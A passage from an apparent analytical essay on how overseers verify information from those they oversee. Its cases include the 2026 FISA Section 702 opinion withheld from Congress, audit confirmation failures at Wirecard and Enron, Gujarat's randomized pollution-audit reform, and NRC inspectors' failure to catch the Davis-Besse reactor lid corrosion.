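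Secrecy also links the two explanations. A member gains less from studying a program she can never discuss, so an agency that classifies more also weakens her incentive to ask. Still, that incentive varies among members. Wyden has spent years on questions that few of his voters can follow.

### The surveillance court's opinion of March 2026

On March 17, 2026, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved another year of collection under Section 702. The court also objected to the filter tools that agencies used to search the data. Its opinion was classified, and Congress was about to vote on renewing the program.

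Eight days later, before the Justice Department had sent the ruling to Congress, Jim Himes, the House committee's senior Democrat, praised the program and said there had been "zero evidence of intentional abuse" since the 2024 reforms (Himes's office, 2026). That may still be true, because any violations the court found may have been unintentional.

A government fact sheet of the same date credited the FBI with 98.9% compliance in searches for Americans' information. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, *Wired* checked seven fact sheets issued that month and found that none mentioned the court's objections. The annual transparency report's framing was selective in a milder way. It said these searches had "slightly increased" in 2025, but *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) puts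 them at 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, a rise of 34%.

The public learned of the ruling on April 9 from the *New York Times*. According to *The American Prospect*, the *Times* had obtained talking points that the administration sent to members of Congress. Wyden then tried to make a short extension of the program conditional on publishing the opinion. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee, objected.

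The two sides compromised on April 30. Congress extended the program for 45 days, and Cotton and the committee's vice chairman, Mark Warner, agreed to ask the administration to release the opinion within 15 days. In their letter, which Wyden's office included in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (2026), they wrote that they "expect" publication but did not name any consequence if the administration refused.

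The administration let the May 15 date pass. On June 3, Wyden (2026) told fellow senators that the opinion described "serious abuses", but he could explain them only in a separate classified letter, which senators and cleared staff had to read in a secure office. He also wrote that searches in a category covering American politicians, activists and journalists had more than tripled in 2025, and that the FBI would not say why.

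The law lapsed on June 12, the day after the House rejected a short-term extension. The missing opinion may not have been the deciding factor, since IBTimes UK reports that House Democrats had refused to support an extension while Bill Pulte, a housing official, was acting Director of National Intelligence. The lapse also put little pressure on the administration to release anything, because the secret ruling allowed collection to continue until March 2027.

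Federal law separately required the government to publish the opinion, or at least an unclassified summary of its legal conclusions, within 180 days. Todd Blanche, then acting Attorney General, told senators in July that he expected to meet the September 13 deadline, but the government missed it. The Justice Department was reportedly appealing the ruling, which might explain some reluctance but would hardly prevent the department from publishing a summary.

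Wyden and another Democratic senator, Adam Schiff, demanded an explanation by November 6. On November 24 the privacy group EPIC sued to obtain the opinion, which was still secret on December 4.

Members could see this document, unlike the interrogation tapes, but they could not debate its details in public before voting, and outside experts could not tell them whether the violations were as serious as Wyden claimed. Wyden says successive administrations have refused to declassify another secret legal matter related to Section 702. Schneier (2026), in *Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse*, advises taking such warnings seriously, and the Clapper episode supports that advice.

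### Briefings for some members

The Trump administration has also had disputes with Congress over who gets briefed. In September 2025, the US military began attacking boats off South America that it said were carrying drugs. On October 24, *Vice Chairman Warner, Ranking Member Himes Call for Transparency* (2025), published by Warner's office, accused the administration of a "clear violation" of its duty to keep the committees informed about the intelligence agencies' part in the attacks. That duty covers intelligence activities and does not by itself entitle the committees to every detail of a military operation.

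Five days later, officials gave about a dozen Republican senators a classified briefing on the legal basis for the attacks and invited no Democrats. The White House said the Pentagon had already held nine bipartisan briefings, according to Roll Call's *Warner demands intel sharing after secret GOP Venezuela briefing* (2025). Warner had obvious partisan reasons to object, but some Republicans who attended partly agreed with him. Mike Rounds said he had not known the meeting would exclude Democrats. Thom Tillis defended the separate briefing but thought Democrats should have one too.

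Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth briefed top lawmakers on November 5. OPB's *Rubio, Hegseth brief lawmakers on boat strikes as frustration grows* (2025) reports that this was their first such briefing in the two months since the boat strikes began.

Some less visible restrictions may matter more in the long run. Senator Tim Kaine complained that the Pentagon had told its officials to communicate with Congress only through its liaison office. This adds an intermediary and cuts off the informal conversations in which members learn what to ask. *Warner criticizes Trump administration's exclusion of Democrats from boat strikes briefing* (Jalonick and Cappelletti, 2025) also describes how the administration canceled Warner's planned meeting with career staff at an intelligence agency after a political activist criticized the meeting.

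Notice to the eight leaders has been uneven too. The administration called only Republicans before striking Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025. Before its attacks on Iran in February 2026, Rubio tried to call all eight leaders and reached seven, according to the White House statement in Townhall's *White House Says ‘Gang of Eight’ Was Properly Notified* (2026). A phone call may satisfy a notice requirement, but it gives a leader little chance to examine the evidence.

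The same eight leaders waited more than nine months for a whistleblower complaint concerning Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence. An employee filed it in May 2025, and the intelligence agencies' inspector general sent it to them in February 2026. According to a letter from Warner's office (2026), the inspector general reported Gabbard as saying that her acting general counsel had never told her she still had to provide security guidance. Warner said the law allowed 21 days. PBS reports that Republicans rejected the complaint itself. They may have been right about its merits, but the leaders could not judge it while the agencies held it.

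## Financial audits and confirmation from outside the client

The intelligence committees could rarely get a second account of a secret program, because few people outside the agencies knew about it. Businesses are easier to check. An auditor can ask a company's bank how much money is in its account and ask its customers what they owe.

In a financial audit, an accounting firm examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present its finances fairly. It offers *reasonable assurance* that the accounts contain no material misstatement from error or fraud. This is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee, since auditors test samples and rely on judgment. They also start from accounts the client prepared, and the client normally chooses the auditor and pays its fees.

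### How auditors rank evidence

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence, a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than the company's own records. Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is better than evidence she obtains indirectly, and originals are better than copies. Together, these principles give a rough hierarchy:

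| Evidence | Example | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Obtained directly from a third party | A letter from the bank to the auditor | The third party, or someone who intercepts the letter |
| Produced by a third party, handed over by the client | A bank statement that the client emails to the auditor | The third party or the client |
| Produced by the client | The client's own record of its cash | The client |
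| The client's answers to questions | A manager's explanation of a large payment | The client |

Answers from the company's staff are never enough by themselves to support a conclusion.

The second kind of evidence is the easiest to overrate, because a bank statement can look authentic even if the client has edited it. The PCAOB doesn't expect auditors to be experts at spotting forgeries. They have to investigate if something suggests that a document is false, but a good forgery may give no such sign. Collecting more documents from the same forger doesn't help, and under the PCAOB's standard, quantity cannot make up for poor quality.

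A new paragraph in the standard covers electronic documents that a client received from outsiders and passed on to the auditor. The auditor must find out where the documents came from and how the client handled them, then test either whether the client changed them or the controls meant to prevent changes. The rule applies to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025 (PCAOB, 2025), so for companies that follow the calendar year, it first covers the 2026 accounts.

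### Confirming a bank balance

*Outside confirmation* is evidence that an overseer obtains directly from a third party, by a route the overseen party does not control. The usual example is a bank confirmation. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, it works roughly like this:

1. The auditor chooses which accounts to confirm.
2. She identifies someone at the bank who knows the balances, and makes sure that she has the right address.
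3. She sends the request herself. It can state the balance and ask the bank whether it agrees, or leave a blank for the bank to fill in.
4. The bank replies directly to her. If it replies to the client instead, she asks it to send the answer again.
5. She compares the answer with the client's accounts and investigates any difference.

If the bank doesn't reply, or replies only by telephone, the auditor needs other evidence. For example, she could view the account on the bank's own secure website.

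A form that leaves the balance blank is usually more reliable than one that states it, because the recipient has to look up the figure, but fewer recipients complete it. The weakest version asks for a reply only if the recipient disagrees. If a company inflates the balances that ten customers owe, and only one in five customers who disagree writes back, the auditor will get two letters. She can't tell whether the other eight agreed or threw the request away, so under the standard she can't rely on this method alone.

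A dishonest client can interfere with confirmation by giving the auditor a false address, so that an accomplice answers, or by offering to post the requests and collect the replies. If the auditor and the bank exchange messages through an electronic service, the client may have influence over the company that runs it. The standard bars auditors from using such a service if the client could override its controls. It also lists warning signs, such as a reply from a different address than the one on the request.

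These precautions respond to enforcement cases in which auditors had failed to keep control of the confirmation process, which the PCAOB cited in the Federal Register (2023) when explaining why it was replacing the previous rule. The SEC, the US securities regulator, approved the replacement in December 2023, and it applies to fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025. CPA Practice Advisor (2023) reports that the old rule required auditors to confirm what customers owed, and the new one adds cash held by third parties. The auditor must either confirm the cash or get direct access to the third party's records.

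Confirmation is better at exposing invented assets than hidden debts. An auditor can write to every bank on the client's list and discover that an account is empty. The auditor can also use the same letter to ask about loans and guarantees, which the PCAOB tells auditors to consider doing. But a client that wants to hide a loan can leave the lender off the list, and then the auditor doesn't know whom to ask.

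### Wirecard's trustee accounts

Wirecard was a German payments company that joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies, in 2018. It said that partner firms processed card payments on its behalf where it had no license. Trustees supposedly held Wirecard's share of the money in Asian bank accounts. BTW Media points out that an auditor needed to verify the whole chain of merchant, processing partner, trustee and bank.

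Wirecard's auditor was EY, one of the four largest accounting firms. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that for three years EY had not asked OCBC, a bank in Singapore, about accounts that supposedly held up to €1 billion of Wirecard's cash. It had instead accepted documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard. EY approved Wirecard's financial statements up to and including those for 2018.

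The trustee was acting for Wirecard and could only describe money that a bank was supposed to be holding, though its letters seemed to be the best kind of evidence because it was formally a third party. After the collapse, EY said this was an elaborate fraud by participants around the world who had set out to deceive. That defense is reasonable up to a point, since even a careful confirmation fails if the outside source is part of the fraud. But an honest bank, if asked, would have exposed the lie no matter how many trustees supported it.

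Even if the current US rule had applied to Wirecard, it might not have prevented this mistake. A trustee is a third party that claims to hold cash, so an auditor could arguably comply by writing to the trustee. Under the rule, auditors should also consider what they know about a source's honesty and independence, and look at the substance of the client's arrangements with third parties. An auditor who did this carefully would have checked the cash with the bank, but one who trusted the trustee might not have seen the need.

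### What KPMG could not verify

In October 2019, the *Financial Times* published internal documents suggesting that much of Wirecard's partner business was fictitious. The company's supervisory board then hired KPMG, another of the four largest audit firms, to investigate. KPMG's *Report on the independent special investigation* (2020), dated April 27, mostly records which evidence was missing.

KPMG could not establish that the transactions of Wirecard's third-party partners from 2016 to 2018 had existed, according to NZ Herald's *KPMG unable to verify Wirecard's third-party profits*. The partners held the data and did not cooperate. The Finanser's *Wirecard versus The Financial Times* (2020) reports that KPMG never received original bank records for €1 billion of payments, and that the trustee quit soon after the investigation began and then refused to help. Accounting Today's *Wirecard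 says KPMG could not review all data for audit* reports that Wirecard delivered some documents months late and repeatedly postponed interviews. KPMG also asked management to declare that it had handed over everything relevant, but management had not made that declaration by the end of the investigation, according to Smith, writing for Investing.com.

Wirecard summarized the findings very differently. The morning after the report's date, Wirecard (2020) told investors that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of false accounting. A few days later, in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), the company said that KPMG had received balance confirmations from Wirecard's partners and trustees. The first statement may have been literally true, but an investigator who can't see the bank records is unlikely to find evidence of fraud in them. This was a good case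 for adverse inference, because a company with €1 billion in the bank can easily ask the bank to confirm it.

In June 2020, two banks in the Philippines said that documents showing Wirecard deposits with them were false. EY refused to approve Wirecard's 2019 financial statements. According to the European Securities and Markets Authority, Wirecard announced on June 22 that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold was missing. It filed for insolvency three days later. More recent German court reports put the missing sum at €1.7 billion, and finanzen.at's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* (2026) says that the insolvency administrator has found no trace of it.

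Having two audit firms protected Wirecard's investors less than it might seem, because both firms read the same forged documents and so were not independent checks. *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents for KPMG special audit* (2022) describes police evidence that Wirecard's chief accountant forged documents in early 2020 about a €50 million payment that had supposedly come from one of the trustee accounts. The documents then went to both KPMG and EY. The accountant denies taking part in the wider fraud. A bank's reply to either firm would have been an independent check.

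BaFin, the German financial supervisor, had outside evidence much earlier but distrusted the people who supplied it. After the *Financial Times* reported suspected accounting fraud at Wirecard's Singapore office in early 2019, BaFin banned investors from making new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months. That April it filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists for suspected market manipulation. Prosecutors dropped the case in September 2020. People who bet against a company do sometimes spread false rumors about it, so BaFin had some reason for suspicion. But the banks' records could have settled the question whatever the journalists' motives.

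### The consequences for EY and for Wirecard's managers

In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest companies. It also fined five individual auditors. The ban was probably the more serious penalty for a firm of EY's size.

Investors have had less success so far. German law allows courts to decide issues shared by many investors' lawsuits in a single *model case*, and Wirecard's shareholders wanted to include claims against EY in theirs. A Bavarian court ruled in February 2025 that they could not, and the Federal Court of Justice agreed in October 2026. According to *Wirecard-Skandal*, a dpa-AFX news report, the model case covers only false information given to the market. The Bavarian court had reasoned that Wirecard's management, not EY, published the accounts and EY's approval of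 them. The journalist Radomsky reports in *Wirecard-Skandal* that another court reduced former shareholders' chances within days of this ruling.

Shareholders can still bring individual suits against EY for failing in its duties as an auditor. But the Federal Court indicated that EY would be liable only for intentional and immoral harm, according to Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach's *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026), a statement by lawyers for the lead claimant. The lawyers, who have an interest in sounding confident, say they can meet this standard and welcome the chance to resume the individual suits.

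To prove intent, investors will need evidence of what EY's auditors knew, and much of that is in EY's files. Heise's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2025) reports that the Federal Court gave the insolvency administrator access to confidential EY material in December 2025.

Former chief executive Markus Braun and two other managers have been on trial in Munich since December 2022. Presiding judge Födisch said in September 2026 that the court had found no indication that the partner business existed, according to finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). One defendant, Oliver Bellenhaus, has largely confirmed the charges. Braun maintains that the business was real and that others stole the profits without his knowledge. The court plans to rule on January 14, 2027, but the date could slip, according to finanzen.ch's *Wirecard* (2026).

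### Enron: what Andersen knew and what it was not told

The American energy company Enron, which went bankrupt in December 2001, kept losses and debts out of its accounts by moving them to separate entities. Under the accounting rules of the time, a company could leave such an entity off its own balance sheet if independent investors controlled it and had put in at least 3% of its capital at their own risk.

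Suppose a company values an asset it owns at $100 million in its accounts, but the asset is worth $60 million. The company helps set up a partnership, which raises $3 million from an outside investor and borrows $97 million from a bank. The company promises to cover the bank's losses. The partnership then buys the asset for $100 million.

The company now reports $100 million in cash, no loss and no new debt. But when the partnership sells the asset for $60 million, it owes the bank $97 million. The investor loses his $3 million, and the company has to pay the other $37 million. The company has kept almost all the risk and only delayed reporting the loss.

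Suppose the company secretly gave the investor $1.5 million of his stake. Only 1.5% of the capital is at risk, so the partnership fails the test, and the company should have included the $97 million debt in its accounts. An auditor who doesn't know about the $1.5 million will get the accounting for the entire deal wrong.

Something similar happened with Chewco, a partnership that Enron helped set up in 1997. The outside investors needed to have about $11 million at risk, but their borrowing was backed by $6.6 million in cash that ultimately came from an Enron venture. Joseph Berardino, the head of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, told Congress in December 2001 that Enron had not disclosed this arrangement to his firm. Once Andersen learned of it, Enron had to correct four years of accounts.

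Andersen knew much more about some of Enron's other deals. Several involved partnerships run by Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, who therefore had an interest on both sides. Andersen had charged for advice on the accounting for these deals. In February 2001, its senior partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, and they kept it. Notes of the meeting show that they discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, the aggressive accounting, and annual fees that might reach $100 million.

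Carl Bass, one of Andersen's technical experts, objected to some of Enron's accounting. The partners responsible for the audit overruled him, and Andersen took him off Enron work after Enron complained.

In the Chewco case, a letter to the bank that lent to the investors might have revealed the cash arrangement. The PCAOB now tells auditors to consider confirming the terms of unusual or complex deals, including possible side agreements. But a letter to a bank would not have helped with Fastow's partnerships, because Andersen already knew the troubling facts and decided to tolerate them. Andersen needed a reason to act on those facts, or someone with the power to overrule the Andersen partners who depended on Enron's fees.

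Wirecard falls somewhere between the two. EY didn't have the bank's answer, but it knew that it hadn't asked.

Congress responded to Enron mainly by changing who supervises auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the PCAOB, which can inspect and fine audit firms, and restricted the consulting that a firm can sell to companies it audits. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) notes that three former SEC chairmen also wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically. Congress did not adopt this requirement, and the client still pays the auditor.

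### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested a more radical change with environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had been required to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the plants agreed that the reports were unreliable. A plant could often buy an audit for less than the cost of taking the measurements.

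The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half for a new system. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the measurements. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
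- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges re-check a sample of plants under the old system, so they could compare reports with measurements in both groups. For particles in smoke, auditors under the old system reported 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Only 19% of the re-checks fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit.

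The estimates for all pollutants together imply roughly the following:

| System | Re-checks within the limit | Auditors' readings within the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 55.7% | 84.5% | 28.8 points |
| New | 61.5% | 66.9% | 5.4 points |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors working under it still reported more particle readings just below the limit than the re-checks supported.

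Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. The threat of these penalties was credible because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants at least once in the year before the study. Accurate reports would probably have had less effect without that threat.

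### Incentives and access

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution under the new one. So the improvement didn't come just from recruiting more honest or capable auditors.

It didn't depend on better access either. Auditors under both systems could enter the plant and take samples with the same equipment, and they arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could still clean up for the day. The systems differed in the auditor's reason to measure properly and report the result. This is the clearest evidence in the section that an overseer with adequate access can still produce worthless reports if the overseen party chooses and pays it.

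Random re-checks can work even when each one is unlikely. If an auditor invents readings at ten plants and each has an independent 20% chance of a re-check, the chance that at least one is re-checked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Under the deterrence condition, it therefore takes a smaller penalty to deter an auditor who lies routinely than one who lies once. A single mismatch would prove little, since pollution varies from day to day, but that variation is a poor explanation for a pattern of mismatches.

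The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They expected the changes to support each other. Re-checks do less good if a plant can still choose a lenient auditor, and randomly assigning auditors does little if the fee doesn't cover the work. They found some evidence that the second-year bonuses helped separately, but it did not come from randomization. The higher fee makes the results harder to interpret, because it gave auditors the money to take measurements and also gave them more to lose if they were caught.

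The Gujarat study also cannot show that good incentives make up for poor access to information, because re-checkers there could take a new sample from the same chimney a few days later. KPMG had no reputation for leniency with Wirecard to protect, and it seems to have tried hard, but it never received the bank records. An audit firm chosen and paid by a regulator would still have needed those records.

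### Looser inspections in the United States

The nearest American equivalent to Gujarat's re-checks is the PCAOB's inspection program, in which inspectors examine the files of individual audits. In June 2026 the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, outlined a planned overhaul in which inspectors would spend less time on individual files and more on each firm's own system for controlling quality (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). On November 2, the SEC approved changes to the quality control standard that he considers the foundation of this plan (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*).

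Reviewing an audit firm's quality control system can reveal why the firm produces many bad audits, while a few files may show only the symptoms. But the system is largely the firm's own description of how it works, so relying on it makes inspectors more dependent on the firms they oversee. The Financial Times' *US regulator's change of tack comes with risk of obscuring audit flaws* (2026) raises a similar concern. The FBI's Woods Procedures also looked thorough as a system, but the Inspector General found the errors by opening the files.

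Other proposed changes would also remove outside scrutiny. In June the PCAOB proposed dropping a requirement that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality control (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). By late August, it was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). The stricter rules on confirmation remain in force, but inspectors who open fewer files will have fewer chances to notice that an auditor never wrote to the bank.

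## Nuclear inspectors on site and the documents they review

Financial auditors learn about a client mostly from its records. Nuclear inspectors read records too, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also stations some of them at every operating nuclear plant in the United States. This gives the agency regular *on-site observation*, which means seeing the overseen activity itself rather than documents about it.

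### How the regulator learns about a plant

The NRC has four main sources of information about a plant:

- The company's submissions, such as event reports and answers to the agency's questions, which federal rules require to be complete and accurate.
- Performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, which the company reports.
- Routine inspections by resident inspectors and visiting specialists.
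- Special inspections, for which the agency sends a team after something has gone wrong.

Federal rules give a resident inspector the same access as a regular plant employee, subject to security and radiation precautions. Employees may not warn their colleagues that an inspector is coming. A resident inspector can enter the control room, read the operators' logs and the staff's reports of faulty equipment, and attend planning meetings.

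Sites usually have two resident inspectors, but about 12% had only one in May 2003, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's investigative agency. The NRC found that seven resident offices had fallen below 90% staffing in 2025, an improvement on previous years.

Resident and visiting inspectors can see only a tiny share of what happens at a plant. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) puts the routine program at 2,012 hours a year for a typical site with two reactors. If 800 people each work 2,000 hours a year at such a site, that is about one inspection hour for every 800 hours of staff work. Some sites get more attention. The Calvert Recorder's *Fewer nuke plant inspections considered* reports about 4,500 hours of NRC inspection activity at the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland in 2018.

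The paperwork is also too much for two inspectors. GAO found that companies typically wrote several hundred problem reports a month at a plant, and inspectors had time to follow up on only some of them. The NRC therefore concentrates on the equipment and activities it considers most important to safety.

### Davis-Besse asks for more time

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows how much inspectors can miss despite this access. Its reactor sat in a steel vessel with a six-inch-thick lid, through which passed 69 tubes called nozzles. The cooling water inside contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can eat through ordinary steel if it leaks and stays wet.

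In the spring of 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles. A nozzle with a crack like that can break off, letting cooling water escape. In August, the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why it was safe to wait. The inspection required shutting the reactor down. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, asked to wait until after a refueling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002.

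In letters to the NRC that fall, FirstEnergy overstated how thoroughly it had inspected the lid in earlier years, when boric acid deposits had hidden many of the nozzles. The NRC had reasons for doubt independent of these letters. All six of the other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked, leaking nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too.

The NRC's staff drafted an order to shut the plant down by the end of December. But officials believed they couldn't order a shutdown for breaking the rule against leaks without direct proof of a leak, which they could get only by shutting the plant down. So they tried to argue instead that the plant might be hazardous, using guidance written for companies that want to change their licenses.

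As part of that argument, the staff estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a cracked nozzle would cause a serious loss of coolant, and a 1 in 370 chance that such a loss would damage the reactor core. Together, these gave an added risk of about 1 in 18,500 per year, above the guidance's general limit of 1 in 100,000. The staff had based the first number partly on FirstEnergy's information and had taken the second from FirstEnergy. GAO's consultants thought the combined estimate was too low because it ignored corrosion of the lid.

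At the end of November, the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade the agency not to issue it. The next day, FirstEnergy offered to shut down by February 16, run the reactor slightly cooler and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle broke. One NRC official considered the measures "window dressing". The agency accepted the offer within days and learned only later that the operator would also have other duties.

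The NRC's Inspector General concluded that the agency had made its decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC disputed this, and GAO could not settle the question because the NRC had kept no record of the meeting at which it decided. FirstEnergy had some reason to doubt that the NRC would order a shutdown. In 28 years the agency had ordered only one operating plant to shut down, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, after finding control room staff asleep on duty there in 1987.

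### A hole in the lid

Davis-Besse shut down in mid-February 2002. In early March, after removing about 900 pounds of boric acid from the lid, workers found three cracked nozzles and a cavity. NRC's *Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* describes the cavity as about five inches long, four inches wide and six inches deep.

The acid had eaten through the lid's ordinary steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick to hold back the reactor's water. The lining was not designed to withstand that pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the reactor core would probably have melted. In 2004 the NRC estimated that the lid would have lasted another two to 13 months.

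### What the inspectors had within reach

The corrosion had gone on for at least four years, and the resident inspectors knew about nearly all of its symptoms. GAO describes four:

| Symptom | What happened | Why nobody pursued it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking coolant | Unexplained leakage rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25, even after a repair in 1999 | The limit was 1 gallon a minute |
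| Acid in the air coolers | The coolers had seldom needed cleaning before 1998, but staff cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001 | The company had made the cleaning routine |
| Clogged air filters | Filters that normally lasted a month clogged hundreds of times, and rust collected on them | NRC reports treated this as a distraction for plant staff |
| Rust on the lid | A company official said he had shown a resident photographs of it in 2000 | Neither resident remembered them, and both said they would have expected the company to clean the lid |

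The company did not finish cleaning the lid in 2000, although its work orders and later reports recorded the job as done. A resident inspector who checked the paperwork would have been reassured, but might have discovered the unfinished work by looking at the lid before the restart.

Compliance with the leak limit also gave false reassurance. FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of what the rules allowed.

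GAO's main explanation was that the resident inspectors did not know what the symptoms meant. They passed some of what they saw to the regional office, but it never reached a specialist who might have recognized the danger. The regional inspector who oversaw work on the lid in 2000 had not heard of the NRC's own warnings about boric acid, although the agency sent plants only a handful of such notices a year.

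The NRC had always considered FirstEnergy a good performer, and under the color-coded rating system it introduced in 2000, Davis-Besse received only green, the best rating. Good performers got fewer inspections. The new system also limited inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance, so the leak no longer appeared in them.

### Access and attention

These inspectors had access to the plant but didn't pay enough attention. They could see evidence for themselves, such as rust on the air filters, without relying on the company to disclose it. But to know what to look for, an inspector needs to understand what is normal and what a departure from it could mean. A leak of 0.2 gallons a minute was only a fifth of the legal limit but more than three times the plant's earlier rate. Comparing each plant with its own history would have made the leak harder to dismiss.

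This is easier to see in hindsight, and GAO acknowledged that even a full team of inspectors might not have followed up, given the size of the plant and the number of reports. But the knowledge they needed already existed. French regulators had responded to nozzle cracks by requiring extensive inspections at every refueling, with the insulation removed so inspectors could see the lid.

The NRC objected that GAO had not acknowledged how heavily the NRC must rely on companies for complete and accurate information. GAO replied that the NRC had chosen to assume FirstEnergy's information was complete. The NRC knew of several warning signs and could have asked for more information.

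GAO made five recommendations, and the NRC disagreed with two. It opposed specific guidance on when to shut a plant down, because it thought its existing rules covered the vast majority of cases and senior managers could judge the rest. Davis-Besse is evidence against that approach, because the managers borrowed guidance from elsewhere and left little record of how they applied it.

The other disagreement was over *safety culture*, meaning how far an organization's habits and attitudes put safety first. GAO wanted the NRC to develop a way to assess it at every plant, as regulators in several other countries did. The NRC thought such assessments were too subjective and could draw it into managing the companies. The worry is reasonable, but after the near-disaster at Davis-Besse, the agency had just spent months assessing the plant's safety culture before letting it restart in March 2004. The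 NRC could evidently make such assessments, and they would be more useful as warnings if it made them before a near-disaster.

### Penalties, and a check of old submissions

In 2005, the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, the largest in its history, and FirstEnergy paid it. In January 2006, the company's nuclear subsidiary admitted that employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC, and it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. A grand jury indicted two former employees and a contractor. Juries convicted the two employees, neither of whom went to prison, and acquitted the contractor.

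The NRC had also banned one of the two, David Geisen, from nuclear work for five years. In 2009, an NRC licensing board set the ban aside because a majority was not convinced he knew the statements were false. It is hard to prove what any one person knew when several people prepare a letter from one another's notes.

The two payments totaled about $33 million. The two-year shutdown cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, according to GAO, so the company stood to lose far more from the hole in its reactor than from the penalties for misleading its regulator.

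Before the restart, FirstEnergy also had to check its old submissions. Reviewers who had not worked on them sampled 20% of those from 1996 to early 2002 and looked for a document supporting each factual statement. They also checked those documents for relevant facts the submission had left out, a step the FBI's Woods Procedures lacked. The NRC (2004) reports that the company disclosed six submissions that might have been materially wrong or incomplete, and later withdrew two from the list.

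NRC inspectors then checked the work. They described a 1989 letter in which the company claimed to test the moisture in an air system three times a week, when it was testing far less often. Someone had also edited a 1997 report about an oil-piping problem to remove a passage about an earlier chance to find it. The inspectors found no sign of widespread violations and were satisfied with the company's new controls.

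The NRC used a similar method for the plant's equipment. It inspected some systems itself and compared its findings with FirstEnergy's reviews of the same systems. If the two matched, the NRC could rely more on the company's reviews of other systems. If they differed, the company had to improve its reviews, and the NRC could do more of its own. An overseer that can't inspect everything can use this method to judge how far to trust a self-assessment.

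### Living beside the people they inspect

An inspector who works at one plant for years may come to see things as its managers do. Resident inspectors live nearby, talk to the same managers every day and may dislike accusing them of carelessness. The NRC limits an inspector's stay at one plant to seven years for this reason.

However, rotation can make it harder for inspectors to notice changes at a plant. A resident inspector who arrived at Davis-Besse in 2000 would have found frequent cleaning of the air coolers already normal, and would not have known from experience that they seldom needed it in 1997.

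Bank supervision offers better evidence of how proximity affects inspectors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve station examiners full time at the largest American banks. In 2009, David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, interviewed staff of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York about how they had supervised banks before the financial crisis. Several described excessive deference to the banks, and one said they had seen "capture" set in within three weeks on the job.

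JPMorgan Chase's "London Whale" losses in 2012 look more like Davis-Besse. The OCC had about 65 examiners at the bank while its traders were making bets that lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left information about the bets out of its regular reports, but also that examiners had received other reports showing the traders were breaking the bank's own risk limits and had not investigated. The examiners may have been too deferential or overwhelmed, but the losses alone don't show which.

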